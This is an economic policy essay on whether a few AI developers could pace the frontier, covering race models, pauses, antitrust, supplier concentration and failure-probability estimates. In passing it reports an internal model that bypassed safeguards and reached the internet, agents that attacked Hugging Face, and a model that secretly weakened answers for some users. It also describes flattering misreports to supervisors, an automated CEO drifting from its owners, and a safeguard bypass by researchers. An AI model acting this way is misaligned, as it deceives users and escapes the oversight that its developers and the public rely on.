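*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that share the risk of a catastrophe. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits.

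A firm's profit grows at a rate α when it races and shrinks at a rate β when its rival does. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more each year if both race, as long as they survive.

In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant λ whenever the stronger firm is above the threshold. Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both move at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no hazard. If both race, profits grow at α − β, but the hazard reduces their expected value at the rate λ. Pacing is therefore worth more if λ is above (1 − g)(α − β), the growth the firms give up by slowing down.

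- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing can't last. Either firm can secure at least the racing payoff by racing, whatever the other does.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. A firm slightly ahead would gain by pacing for a while, even against a rival that never slows down.

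Suppose racing raises a firm's profit by 50 percent a year, a rival's racing lowers it by 30 percent, and safety research moves at half the speed of racing, with all rates compounding continuously. The cutoffs are then hazards of 0.10 and 0.25 a year, or about a 10 percent and a 22 percent annual chance of disaster. If safety research moves at 0.8 of the speed of racing, the cutoffs fall to about 4 and 10 percent. Faster safety research makes a pact easier to keep because each firm gives up less by waiting for it.

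Gan's lower case, a 25 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months, implies an average hazard of about 0.19 a year, which is in the range where either outcome is possible. His main case, at 75 percent, is far above that range. A developer that expected a 10 percent chance spread over thirty years would estimate a hazard of only 0.004 a year, and would race. The pact thus depends heavily on what the developers believe about the danger. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and any concern for other people would make pacing more attractive.

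In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example where one firm has a small lead. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader earns 1.5 percent less than if it had raced throughout. If the rival would slow down too, slowing down is the better choice. This small loss is enough to keep both firms racing when neither trusts the other to slow down.

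Pacing also has to start early enough. If two evenly matched firms are only a little above the threshold, both pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, waiting would mean many months of danger and lost growth, so they keep racing.

The same threat that keeps the price-fixing sellers from cutting prices works here. Both firms pace as long as neither has ever raced, and if either one races, both race forever after. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat is believable, and it supports permanent pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing.

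Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms. If adding firms left the total harm from rivals that race at β, the same comparison would give the same lower cutoff. More firms could still make agreement less likely, because each one has to believe that the danger is high enough. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of believing this, the chance that all of them did would be 64 percent with two firms, 51 percent with three and 26 percent with six. Shared evidence about the danger would shrink those differences.

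### Hidden models

Developers use their newest models internally before anyone outside sees them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag L between building a model and releasing it. A firm that breaks the pact can race for all of L while its rival keeps to the agreed pace. By the time the rival notices and races too, the cheater has a lead of L(1 − g), which it keeps.

The table applies their formula to the example above, with a discount rate of 30 percent a year and safety at half the racing speed.

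| Annual chance of disaster above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 9.5% | None |
| 10.4% | 4 months |
| 11.3% | 8 months |
| 13.9% | 22 months |
| 18.1% | 55 months |
| 22% or more | Any |

Secrecy matters most when the danger is barely high enough to justify a pact. A delay of a few months in detecting a violation could then destroy the pact, whereas in more dangerous cases the firms could tolerate a delay of years.

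Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and track its research. Their analysis probably overstates the temptation to cheat, because it assumes that a hidden AI model creates no danger until its release. In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations during security tests, so a developer racing in secret would bear some of the risk before it earned any profit.

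### The record up to October 2026

In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company with a significant lead has time to pause, so the condition makes sense for one company. But if every developer adopted it, nobody would pause in a close race, because nobody would have a significant lead. The best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index has typically kept its place for about seven weeks.

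In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies added to the pressure for a common rule by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development.

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September, it stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI said the second pause hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Neither pause was part of an agreement with a rival. They show that a leading developer will accept a delay when its own systems fail, which is easier than accepting one to keep a promise.

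On 12 September Amodei published his call to pace the frontier. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all voiced support. Mark Zuckerberg did not, and a few days later he suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Meta is one of five large American developers, so a fifth of the group was already reluctant.

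The first joint document followed on 29 September, when the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Gan, each company promises internal controls on what its models can do, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

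All five of the largest American developers, including Meta, signed the accord, so a group of this size can agree on something within weeks. But these terms were easy to accept, because no company has to give up a lead and a signatory that neglects its audits gains much less than one that secretly trains a stronger model. The accord also doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so it does little to shorten the lag that makes secret racing attractive.

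Rivals kept releasing models while OpenAI held one back. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days later, at first with restricted access. These releases fit the race that pessimists predict, but they could also fit an eventual slowdown. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind develops at full speed, and both firms slow down only once it has caught up. Stronger evidence would be whether developers slow down once they are level.

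### What has followed since October

Next, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, from November until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it was a different kind of restraint from OpenAI's pauses.

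The delay is at least six weeks, nearly as long as a typical lead. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use the model to make its successors more capable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. But smaller-scale research continues and will recover some of the lost time, so anyone checking a joint pause would have to look at experiments as well as the largest training runs.

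Investors did not obviously punish the company. Anthropic's shares, listed on 19 November, rose 16 percent on the day of the announcement. A broker began recommending the stock that day and it also joined a major index, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered within hours with their own essay, proposing a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limit would rise in steps as developers prove that their safeguards work. Business Standard reports that OpenAI also wants common standards, so that careful companies don't lose out to faster ones. Neither outlet reports that OpenAI matched Anthropic's delay.

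The two companies differ on who should enforce a limit. Amodei wants federal law to require tests and outside audits, let a regulator block dangerous models, and slow the strongest ones. He also proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help improve its successors. OpenAI's essay leaves open what government should do and what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to a longer Chinese edition of the same article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

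The developers also don't yet share a way to measure how advanced their models are. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate it in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. If developers agreed to stop at a given level but measured it differently, each could claim to be below it.

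Slowing down might also suit the leading developers for business reasons. Each stronger model costs more than the last, and Semafor's Reed Albergotti argues that investors would more easily see a path to profit if laboratories stopped spending billions on an endless race. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that favour it. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, while the argument over AI is happening in public. A pact that raises profits is easier to keep, since its members have two reasons to honour it, but it also looks much more like a cartel.

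### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal in themselves, usually without considering their benefits. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits against harm to competition. A joint pause restricts output, so it risks being treated as illegal in itself.

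Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies the law to four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause. This raises little concern, because the law requires an agreement, and courts have refused to treat firms that merely follow one another as if they had made one.
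- The developers sign a contract to pause together. This carries considerable risk.
- Each developer signs with the same outside auditor, which tells all of them to pause when any model fails. This may still restrict output jointly, though an independent auditor with fixed tests could help to persuade a court to apply the rule of reason.
- A law orders the pause. Obeying it doesn't violate competition law.

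The first version resembles what the developers did in 2026, when each announced its own restraint and hoped that others would follow. Such tacit cooperation is lawful, but in laboratory experiments it becomes difficult as a group grows from two to four or five. A contract would help most in that range, but it would be legally risky.

Felstead thinks most safety cooperation, such as testing one another's models, would probably survive a legal challenge. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025. The threat of a lawsuit can still deter companies from cooperating, because state attorneys general and private parties can sue, not just federal authorities. According to UA.News, OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

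Lawmakers could remove much of the doubt. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees the rule of reason for joint research, and parties that notify the authorities can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. The Act excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that are transparent, temporary, open to review and tied to a specific safety problem. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would exempt the exchange of information and assistance about frontier risks, following a 2015 law on cybersecurity. That bill would make sharing warnings safer, but it doesn't mention joint pauses.

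The authorities could also act without Congress. The Department of Justice can tell companies in advance how it is likely to view a plan, although that doesn't bind private plaintiffs. Until December 2024, official guidelines protected most research collaborations if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. In a field of five, a pact of two developers could have met that test, but a pact of three could not, because only two would have remained outside. The guidelines would have protected the agreements least able to slow the field. Felstead therefore favours new guidelines with a safe harbour written for AI safety.

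Competition law therefore seems a surmountable obstacle to a narrow pause with published conditions. It is a stronger objection to an open-ended agreement on development speed, which could protect the leaders' profits as easily as the public. Gan would treat rules on the pace of research separately from agreements on prices or output, but admits that his model doesn't prove that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

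### Developers outside an American pact

No Chinese developer signed the White House accord, and an American exemption from competition law couldn't make one join. In September 2026 Moonshot and Alibaba were within six months of the record. A developer outside the accord is in the position of Selten's outsider, which gains from others' restraint without holding back itself. An outsider to a safety pact would also benefit from any reduction in danger the members achieved.

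American developers lead Chinese developers by about seven months on average, which roughly limits how long an American pause could last. If every American developer delayed its next model by 90 days and Chinese developers kept their pace, the lead would shrink to about four months. A six-week delay would use up about a fifth of the seven months. The loss might be smaller, because some followers learn from the leaders' models and would have less to copy. American export controls also slow Chinese developers without their agreement.

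These margins allow pauses of weeks or a few months, enough to finish a security upgrade or test a model properly. They don't allow the 69-month takeoff that Gan calculates for a common rule. A long slowdown would need China's participation.

Governments could reduce the number of parties to that larger agreement. If Washington and Beijing each limited their own developers by law, the companies would not need to trust one another or worry about competition law, and two states would have to agree instead of eight or ten companies. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In the theory of repeated competition, cooperation is easiest to sustain between two parties, for whom a weight of 0.50 on the future is enough. Hidden progress would be the harder problem, since each government would have to accept inspectors in its most secret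 laboratories or tolerate a long delay before it discovered that the other had cheated.

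## Few developers supplying many competing firms

An agreement among developers, or between the US and China, would limit how fast AI models improve, but the pressure in the production web comes from the many thousands of firms that buy the models. If those firms all depend on three to six developers, the developers could restrain all of them at once, or pass the same mistake to all of them. Both possibilities depend on how easily customers can switch suppliers, and two events in 2026 gave some evidence about this.

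### Why firms automate whoever supplies them

In a hypothetical market, a hundred freight companies each spend 95 to deliver a load and charge 100. Dispatching software built on an AI model would save them 10 per load, and the developer charges 2 per load to use it.

- The first company to adopt the software spends 87 per load. It cuts its price to 93 and takes customers from the others.
- A company that keeps its human dispatchers now loses 2 on every load, so it either adopts the software or shrinks.
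- Once most companies have adopted, the price falls towards 87. A company that still wants a person to approve each route has no spare profit to pay for one.
- When a faster version arrives that works best without approval, the same thing happens again.

These steps would be the same with one developer or twenty. The number of developers matters mainly because it affects the fee. Developers that compete for customers push the fee down towards the cost of running the model. A single developer could charge nearly 10, and a company with human dispatchers would then be only slightly more expensive than an automated one. A monopoly might therefore weaken the pressure by keeping most of the savings for itself. Three to six developers probably won't weaken it, as long as they keep undercutting one another.

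The ability to raise prices may be the least important part of a supplier's power. Akimitsu argues that when an input is a small part of a product's cost, the buyer hardly notices a higher price but suffers badly if the supply stops. He is writing about chips and minerals, but the same would hold for a freight company that spends 2 out of 87 on AI.

Firms are adopting AI quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue more than tripled between the start of 2026 and August, though some of that revenue comes from individual subscribers. Many customers use several suppliers. Akimitsu found usage on OpenRouter spread across about a dozen providers, though OpenRouter's customers aren't typical.

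### Conditions that every supplier attaches

Suppose every developer required its customers to have a person approve each large payment. Freight companies could then keep people in charge without falling behind, because no competitor could gain by dropping the approval. They would all pass the cost on in their prices, as they would with a fuel tax.

This works only if nearly every adequate supplier takes part. If five developers require approval and a sixth doesn't, the sixth developer's customers can undercut everyone else's. The most permissive supplier therefore sets the standard, if its model is good enough and it can serve the extra customers. For freight companies, that probably means getting all ten developers within a year of the record to take part. Open-weight models are even harder to cover because a company can run one on its own computers, where the developer can't monitor its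 use or switch it off.

The supplier also has to notice when a customer breaks the condition. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, show what a developer can monitor. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), small AI systems called classifiers check requests for signs of dangerous cybersecurity work. If they block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, which helps it investigate misuse but has lost it some goodwill.

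A classifier can recognise a request for an attack program from its text, but it can't tell whether a dispatcher read a route before clicking "approve". Competition would favour the companies whose staff clicked fastest, and within a few years approval could involve very little review. Enforcing a human-approval condition would probably require auditors inside the customers' companies, which is much more intrusive than filtering requests.

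Customers do push back against suppliers' restrictions. AI Central's *Grounded* describes a restriction that made Fable 5 give weaker answers, without telling the user, to anyone who seemed to be developing a frontier language model. Anthropic had disclosed it on page 13 of a 319-page document. Developers found it within hours, and Anthropic apologised within two days and agreed to tell users whenever the restriction applied, but did not remove it. Anthropic could probably keep the restriction partly because Fable 5 was the most capable model it had ever offered the public. A supplier with a weaker product might have had to remove it.

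The closest thing to a common condition in 2026 is a draft framework that Anthropic is writing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It covers jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The partners would score each jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily others could find it. Developers could then respond to the same discovery in the same way. But because the framework deals with attackers, it wouldn't apply to a freight company that replaces its managers with AI.

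Extending the human approval requirement to ordinary customers would be harder commercially. The first developer to do this would lose sales to the others, so the developers would need an agreement, which would carry the legal risks of any joint limit on output.

### One flaw, many customers

A developer can spread a mistake to the firms it supplies as easily as it can impose a condition on them. If a model tends to give its supervisors a flattering account of its work, every company that uses it would have the same problem, and a board that compared its company's results with those of competitors using the same model would notice nothing odd.

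Having fewer suppliers doesn't change the average share of customers with a flawed model. For example, if each developer has a 5 percent chance of shipping a serious flaw and customers are spread evenly, that share is 5 percent whether there are six developers or one. However, a single developer's flaw reaches all customers at the same time. Three independent developers would almost never all ship a flaw together, but they are more likely than a single developer to leave at least a third of customers with a flawed model.

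The harm from a failure in one developer's model depends on whether companies using other models can make up for it. If a third of freight companies lose their dispatching software for a week, the rest can carry some of the loads. If they all lose it, shops run out of food. When erosion is slow, companies using a different model are useful mainly as a comparison, which gives people a chance to see that something is wrong.

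A shared flaw can cause lasting harm only if it stays hidden until companies depend on the model and they have no ready replacement. Akimitsu cites research on natural disasters, which found that firms lost most when a damaged supplier had made something specific and hard to replace. Intermediaries could make AI harder to replace. Anthropic's partner Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, will build products on Claude for banks, hospitals and governments. A bank that buys one of these products may not know how to change the underlying model.

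Central supply also makes repairs quicker. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Before the model went back on sale, Anthropic trained and installed a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, and customers didn't have to do anything. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one, which affects every customer.

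### What happened when a supplier withdrew

Critch claims in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that removing any one company wouldn't stop the process. Two withdrawals in 2026 partly test this claim.

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to that model and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. By 9:59 p.m., according to AI Central, software that called either model was getting an error message recommending Opus 4.8.

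Anthropic's own products switched users to another model almost automatically. The Estonian publication Arvutimaailm's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that new sessions went to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8, while sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error. Anthropic advised companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software to move to other models.

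A substitute was therefore available within five hours, usually from the same supplier. This shows how fast customers could switch, but Anthropic's two accounts don't include how many went to a competitor. Switching was also easier in this case because the model was only three days old, and hardly any company could have reorganised itself around it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a law firm's note to clients, suggests that switching would be harder for companies with models embedded in internal tools and autonomous agents. These may send requests automatically, and a company would have to find all of those connections before it could switch.

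Removing Fable 5 also did little to stop people from using the technique that had worried the government. Anthropic tested eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, which covers only one narrow task.

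Access returned on 1 July, but Mehta (2026), in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*, reported that Anthropic planned to remove the model from ordinary subscriptions a week later and charge for each use. This commercial decision would affect subscribers who wouldn't pay extra in much the same way as the government's order.

The second withdrawal was slower and came from the supplier itself. Cursor, a tool for writing software, lets its users choose among models from several developers. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access to its models, proposing 12 November as the date, and that it wouldn't provide any new models before then. OpenAI doubted that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), and pointed to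 Elon Musk's admission in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs.

Most Cursor users did not need to switch models. Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models served about 5 percent of its user traffic (The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*, 2026). He had reason to play down the loss, but even if the share were several times higher, other suppliers would still serve most of the traffic. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company would keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor.

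Users who prefer OpenAI's models can still pay for them directly and connect them to Cursor. *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that this doesn't work for autocomplete, background agents or automations. Users would therefore have to accept another developer's model for these features, which run with the least human attention.

Both cases support Critch's claim for single suppliers, since rivals were eager to sell and older models could do most of the work. Neither case shows what would happen if every supplier withdrew at once. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Even that would leave existing models running, so stopping the production web through its suppliers would mean withdrawing models that companies already use. A government could conceivably order ten developers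 to do this, but not ten thousand, and it could not recall an open-weight model at all.

The order would also have to come early. Late in Critch's story, people depend on the automated companies for food and power, so cutting off their AI would harm the people the order was meant to protect.

### Whether well-behaved AI would still push people out

Christiano raised a different objection in the comments beneath Critch's post. If each company's AI did what its owners wanted, the companies would automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as they could. But their profits would still go to shareholders, who could spend them on whatever people need. Competition might let us predict how the machines produce, he argued, but it doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds. He concluded that the AI in Critch's story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense, meaning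 it pursues something other than what its owners want.

Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees and that boards choose to give some of it up. To keep pace with rivals, they stop checking in with an automated chief executive, even after the AI warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely. Without correction, small losses compound, so a process that preserves 99.99 percent of what people value at each step preserves about 37 percent after ten thousand steps and practically nothing after a million.

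Christiano disagreed that such an AI was only slightly flawed. To him, an assistant that keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting away from what the owner wants is a standard example of misalignment. He also thought that keeping human values would be too small a disadvantage for competition to matter. He estimated that if everyone else reinvests 99 percent of their income and one person reinvests 95 percent, that person's share of the world will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income reinvested, the fall is smaller, about 31 percent.

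The argument depends heavily on how much growth a person gives up by insisting on keeping people in charge. The table uses the same simple calculation for this case. A person whose wealth grows more slowly than the economy by a fraction c of the growth rate keeps G^(−c) of their original share once the economy has grown G-fold.

| Growth rate given up | Share kept after 10-fold growth | Share kept after 10,000-fold growth |
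|---|---|---|
| 4% | 91% | 69% |
| 10% | 79% | 40% |
| 25% | 56% | 10% |
| 50% | 32% | 1% |

Christiano's case is strongest for owners of capital, who can live comfortably on a slowly shrinking share. But a freight company that spends 95 per load while its competitors spend 87 fails within a year or two, whatever its share of the world economy would have been in the long run. So companies that keep people in charge could disappear, as Critch expects, while their former owners put the money into automated companies and grow richer, as Christiano expects. People who own nothing and lose their wages are in a much worse position, and the exchange between Critch and Christiano contains little that would help them. Owning shares isn't complete protection either, because, as another commenter pointed out, a company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live.

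Critch's second argument, the weakest part of his case, was that the parts of each company or culture devoted to production would cooperate with one another and overwhelm everyone else. Christiano asked for an example, and said that if American and Chinese manufacturers shared their methods freely, the ones that charged for theirs would do better. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why producers would strike better bargains than governments do.

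A third commenter suggested that the two disagreed about how hard it is to check on an AI. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, then competition is leading the boards to give up easy checks, and a rule requiring them would help. If checking takes a large part of the effort that went into training the AI, the boards never really had control.

The number of developers matters in both cases. If checks are easy, the danger is that individual customers will choose to skip them, and a handful of developers could help by making them a condition of sale. If checks are very hard, the outcome depends on the quality of the original training, which a few developers do for everyone. It would then matter a great deal how careful those developers were, because no condition of sale could make up for careless training.

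### Two supplier countries and many hosts

In variant 1c of the production web, countries attract automated companies by loosening their rules. Any country can do this, so there could be nearly two hundred competitors. But frontier developers are concentrated in the United States and China, and the companies a country attracts still need a model to run on.

The Fable 5 order showed how far a supplier country's power reaches, because it applied to foreign nationals wherever they were. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, an article on the business technology site UC Today, concludes that the US government could in principle suspend any frontier model worldwide, without warning or an exception for allies. A small country with no rules on automation could not restore the service. Akimitsu relates this power to work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who described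 how governments can use control of the central points in a global network to shut others out.

Washington used this power over a security concern that lasted less than three weeks. Using it to keep people in charge of foreign companies would be a much larger step, and it would work only if China did the same. If American models came with a human-approval rule and Chinese models didn't, companies in permissive countries would buy Chinese ones, as many of OpenRouter's customers already do. Each government would also have a reason to loosen the conditions, because it would want its own developers to win those customers.

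Using the power gives other countries a reason to escape it. Arvutimaailm reports that Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety, responded to the suspension by raising the question of technological sovereignty and pointing to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips. By comparison, OpenAI plans to spend roughly $50 billion on computing power in 2026. Britain would also still depend on others for hardware, since one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and another does almost 90 percent of the advanced packaging. But a country needs much less money to stay a year behind the frontier, and that may be enough to supply its own companies.

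Critch and another commenter disagreed about how the large powers would behave. The commenter thought that the United States, its allies and China were few enough to bargain with one another and strong enough to force a slowdown. The commenter argued that these powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction, and that honest AI advisers would warn them in time. Critch was less confident. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, compared with at most about a 3 percent chance of a takeover by a single power.

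The commenter allowed that the outlook could change in one case, if AI let small companies and countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them. Open-weight models are the most likely way for that to happen. If a published model became good enough to run companies without people, neither the US nor the Chinese government could withdraw it, no matter how few developers remained at the frontier.

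## Estimating how the failure probability shifts with three to six developers

Having only a few developers may do little to relieve the competitive pressure on firms that adopt AI, but it could still make the developers themselves less likely to cause a disaster. An estimate therefore has to treat the two dangers separately.

Let D be the chance that a frontier developer's own system causes a catastrophe, for instance by escaping its control. Let E be the chance that competition among adopting firms ends human control, given that no developer has caused a catastrophe first. People have to get past both dangers, so the total chance of catastrophe is

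P = 1 − (1 − D)(1 − E)

If the two dangers are independent, E stays the same however careful or careless the developers are.

Every input is illustrative. Nobody has measured E, so I use a round 20 percent. One set of values for D comes from the 2013 race model, with enmity of 1, μ = 2 and teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The other comes from Gan's main case, which starts from a 75 percent risk with three developers. In the 2013 model, D is 33 percent with three developers, so P is 1 − (2/3 × 0.8), or 47 percent.

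| Developers | D, simple race | P, simple race | D, Gan | P, Gan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 92% | 81% | 85% |
| 6 | 67% | 73% | 81% | 85% |
| 5 | 60% | 68% | 81% | 85% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 81% | 85% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 75% | 80% |
| 2 | 0% | 20% | 53% | 62% |
| 1 | 0% | 20% | 6% | 25% |

Gan's common rule also gives 25 percent, whatever the number of developers.

Suppose the field would otherwise have grown to twenty developers but stays at three, four, five or six, each equally likely. P then falls from 92 to 62 percent in the simple race, and from 85 to 84 percent in Gan's model. If newcomers in Gan's model add to the total hazard instead of dividing it among more developers, P falls from about 98 to 87 percent. Keeping the field small therefore lowers P by 1 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model.

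### Why the two models disagree

In the simple race, a winner that takes every precaution runs no risk, and two teams are careful enough to bring D to zero. In Gan's model, even a developer that isn't rushing runs some risk.

The models also differ in how much harm extra rivals can do. Doubling the number of teams in the simple race halves the winner's safety if safety is already below its maximum. In Gan's model, three developers already race so hard that further rivals can shorten the 18-month takeoff by only about three and a half months.

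Part of the gap between the two models comes from their different starting risks. If μ is 0.75 instead of 2, three teams in the simple race have a 75 percent chance of disaster, the same as three developers in Gan's model. Going from three teams to six then raises D by 12.5 percentage points instead of 33, compared with 6 in Gan's model. But fitting the simple race to Gan's lower case, where three developers have a 25 percent risk, widens the gap. This requires μ = 2.25, and six teams then have a 62.5 percent risk, compared with 29 percent in Gan's model.

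The most believable of the three is the version of Gan's model in which newcomers add hazard. In that version, the failure probability differs by about 11 percentage points between three and six developers.

### Which input moves the result most

Lowering D by one percentage point lowers P by 1 − E points, or 0.8 points when E is 20 percent. Lowering E by one point lowers P by 1 − D points. With three developers, that is 0.67 points in the simple race but only 0.25 in Gan's main case, because there a developer has usually caused a catastrophe before erosion could matter.

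The table changes one assumption at a time. E is 20 percent unless the row gives another value.

| Inputs | P with six developers | P with three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple race | 73% | 47% | 27 points |
| Simple race, E = 5% | 68% | 37% | 32 points |
| Simple race, E = 50% | 83% | 67% | 17 points |
| Simple race, teams know their own capability | 77% | 60% | 17 points |
| Simple race, e = 0.5 and μ = 5 | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
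| Gan, 75% case | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| Gan, 75% case, E = 5% | 82% | 76% | 6 points |
| Gan, 75% case, E = 50% | 91% | 88% | 3 points |
| Gan, 75% case, newcomers add hazard | 91% | 80% | 11 points |
| Gan, 25% case | 43% | 40% | 3 points |
| Gan, 25% case, newcomers add hazard | 51% | 40% | 11 points |
| Gan, common rule | 25% | 25% | 0 points |

The assumptions behind D affect P most. With three developers and E at 20 percent, P ranges from 20 percent in the mild race to 80 percent in Gan's main case. Raising E from 5 to 50 percent adds 30 percentage points to P in the simple race and 11 in Gan's main case. Changing the number of developers never shifts P by more than 32 points, and usually shifts it by far less.

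Gan also varies the prize for commercial leadership. If the prize makes up a quarter rather than half of what the industry stands to earn, three developers have a 49 percent chance of catastrophe and P falls from 80 to 59 percent. So halving the prize's share lowers the risk about as much as removing one of the three developers.

A few suppliers might also lower E by attaching common terms to their models. Suppose this lowers E to 15 percent with six suppliers and 10 percent with three. With three, P falls from 47 to 40 percent in the simple race and from 80 to 77.5 percent in Gan's main case. Under Gan's common rule, the same cut in E lowers P from 25 to 15 percent. Supplier terms reduce P more once the developers are safe, because the world is then more likely to last long enough for erosion to be the main danger.

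### A limit for each developer is different from a limit for all

Gan's 25 percent depends on a nearly complete halt to research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* has a more modest target. In its worked example, the cap on each company's risk would keep the United States ahead of China but leave a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. With E at 20 percent, that gives a P of 52 percent. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and offers its figures only "for the sake of example".

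With three companies, it translates the 40 percent into an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month. This fits if each company runs that risk for 18 months, since 54 company-months at 1 percent each give a total risk of 42 percent. With six companies and the same monthly limit per company, the total would be 66 percent. To keep it at 42 percent, a regulator would have to halve each company's limit to 0.5 percent a month.

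This problem does not appear under Gan's common rule because his main version divides a fixed hazard among the developers, however many there are. A real regulator that licensed each company separately would have to count them, or divide a limit for the whole field among them. Each newcomer would then reduce everyone else's allowance, which would give existing developers a reason to oppose new entrants, even safe ones.

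### Averaging over an uncertain number

Nobody knows how many frontier developers there will be when the danger is greatest. Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the number of companies making frontier systems at five to ten in the United States alone, so a count above six wouldn't be surprising once Chinese developers are included. For illustration, give these weights to the possible numbers:

- 5 percent to one developer
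- 15 percent to two
- 15 percent to each of three, four, five and six
- 20 percent to ten

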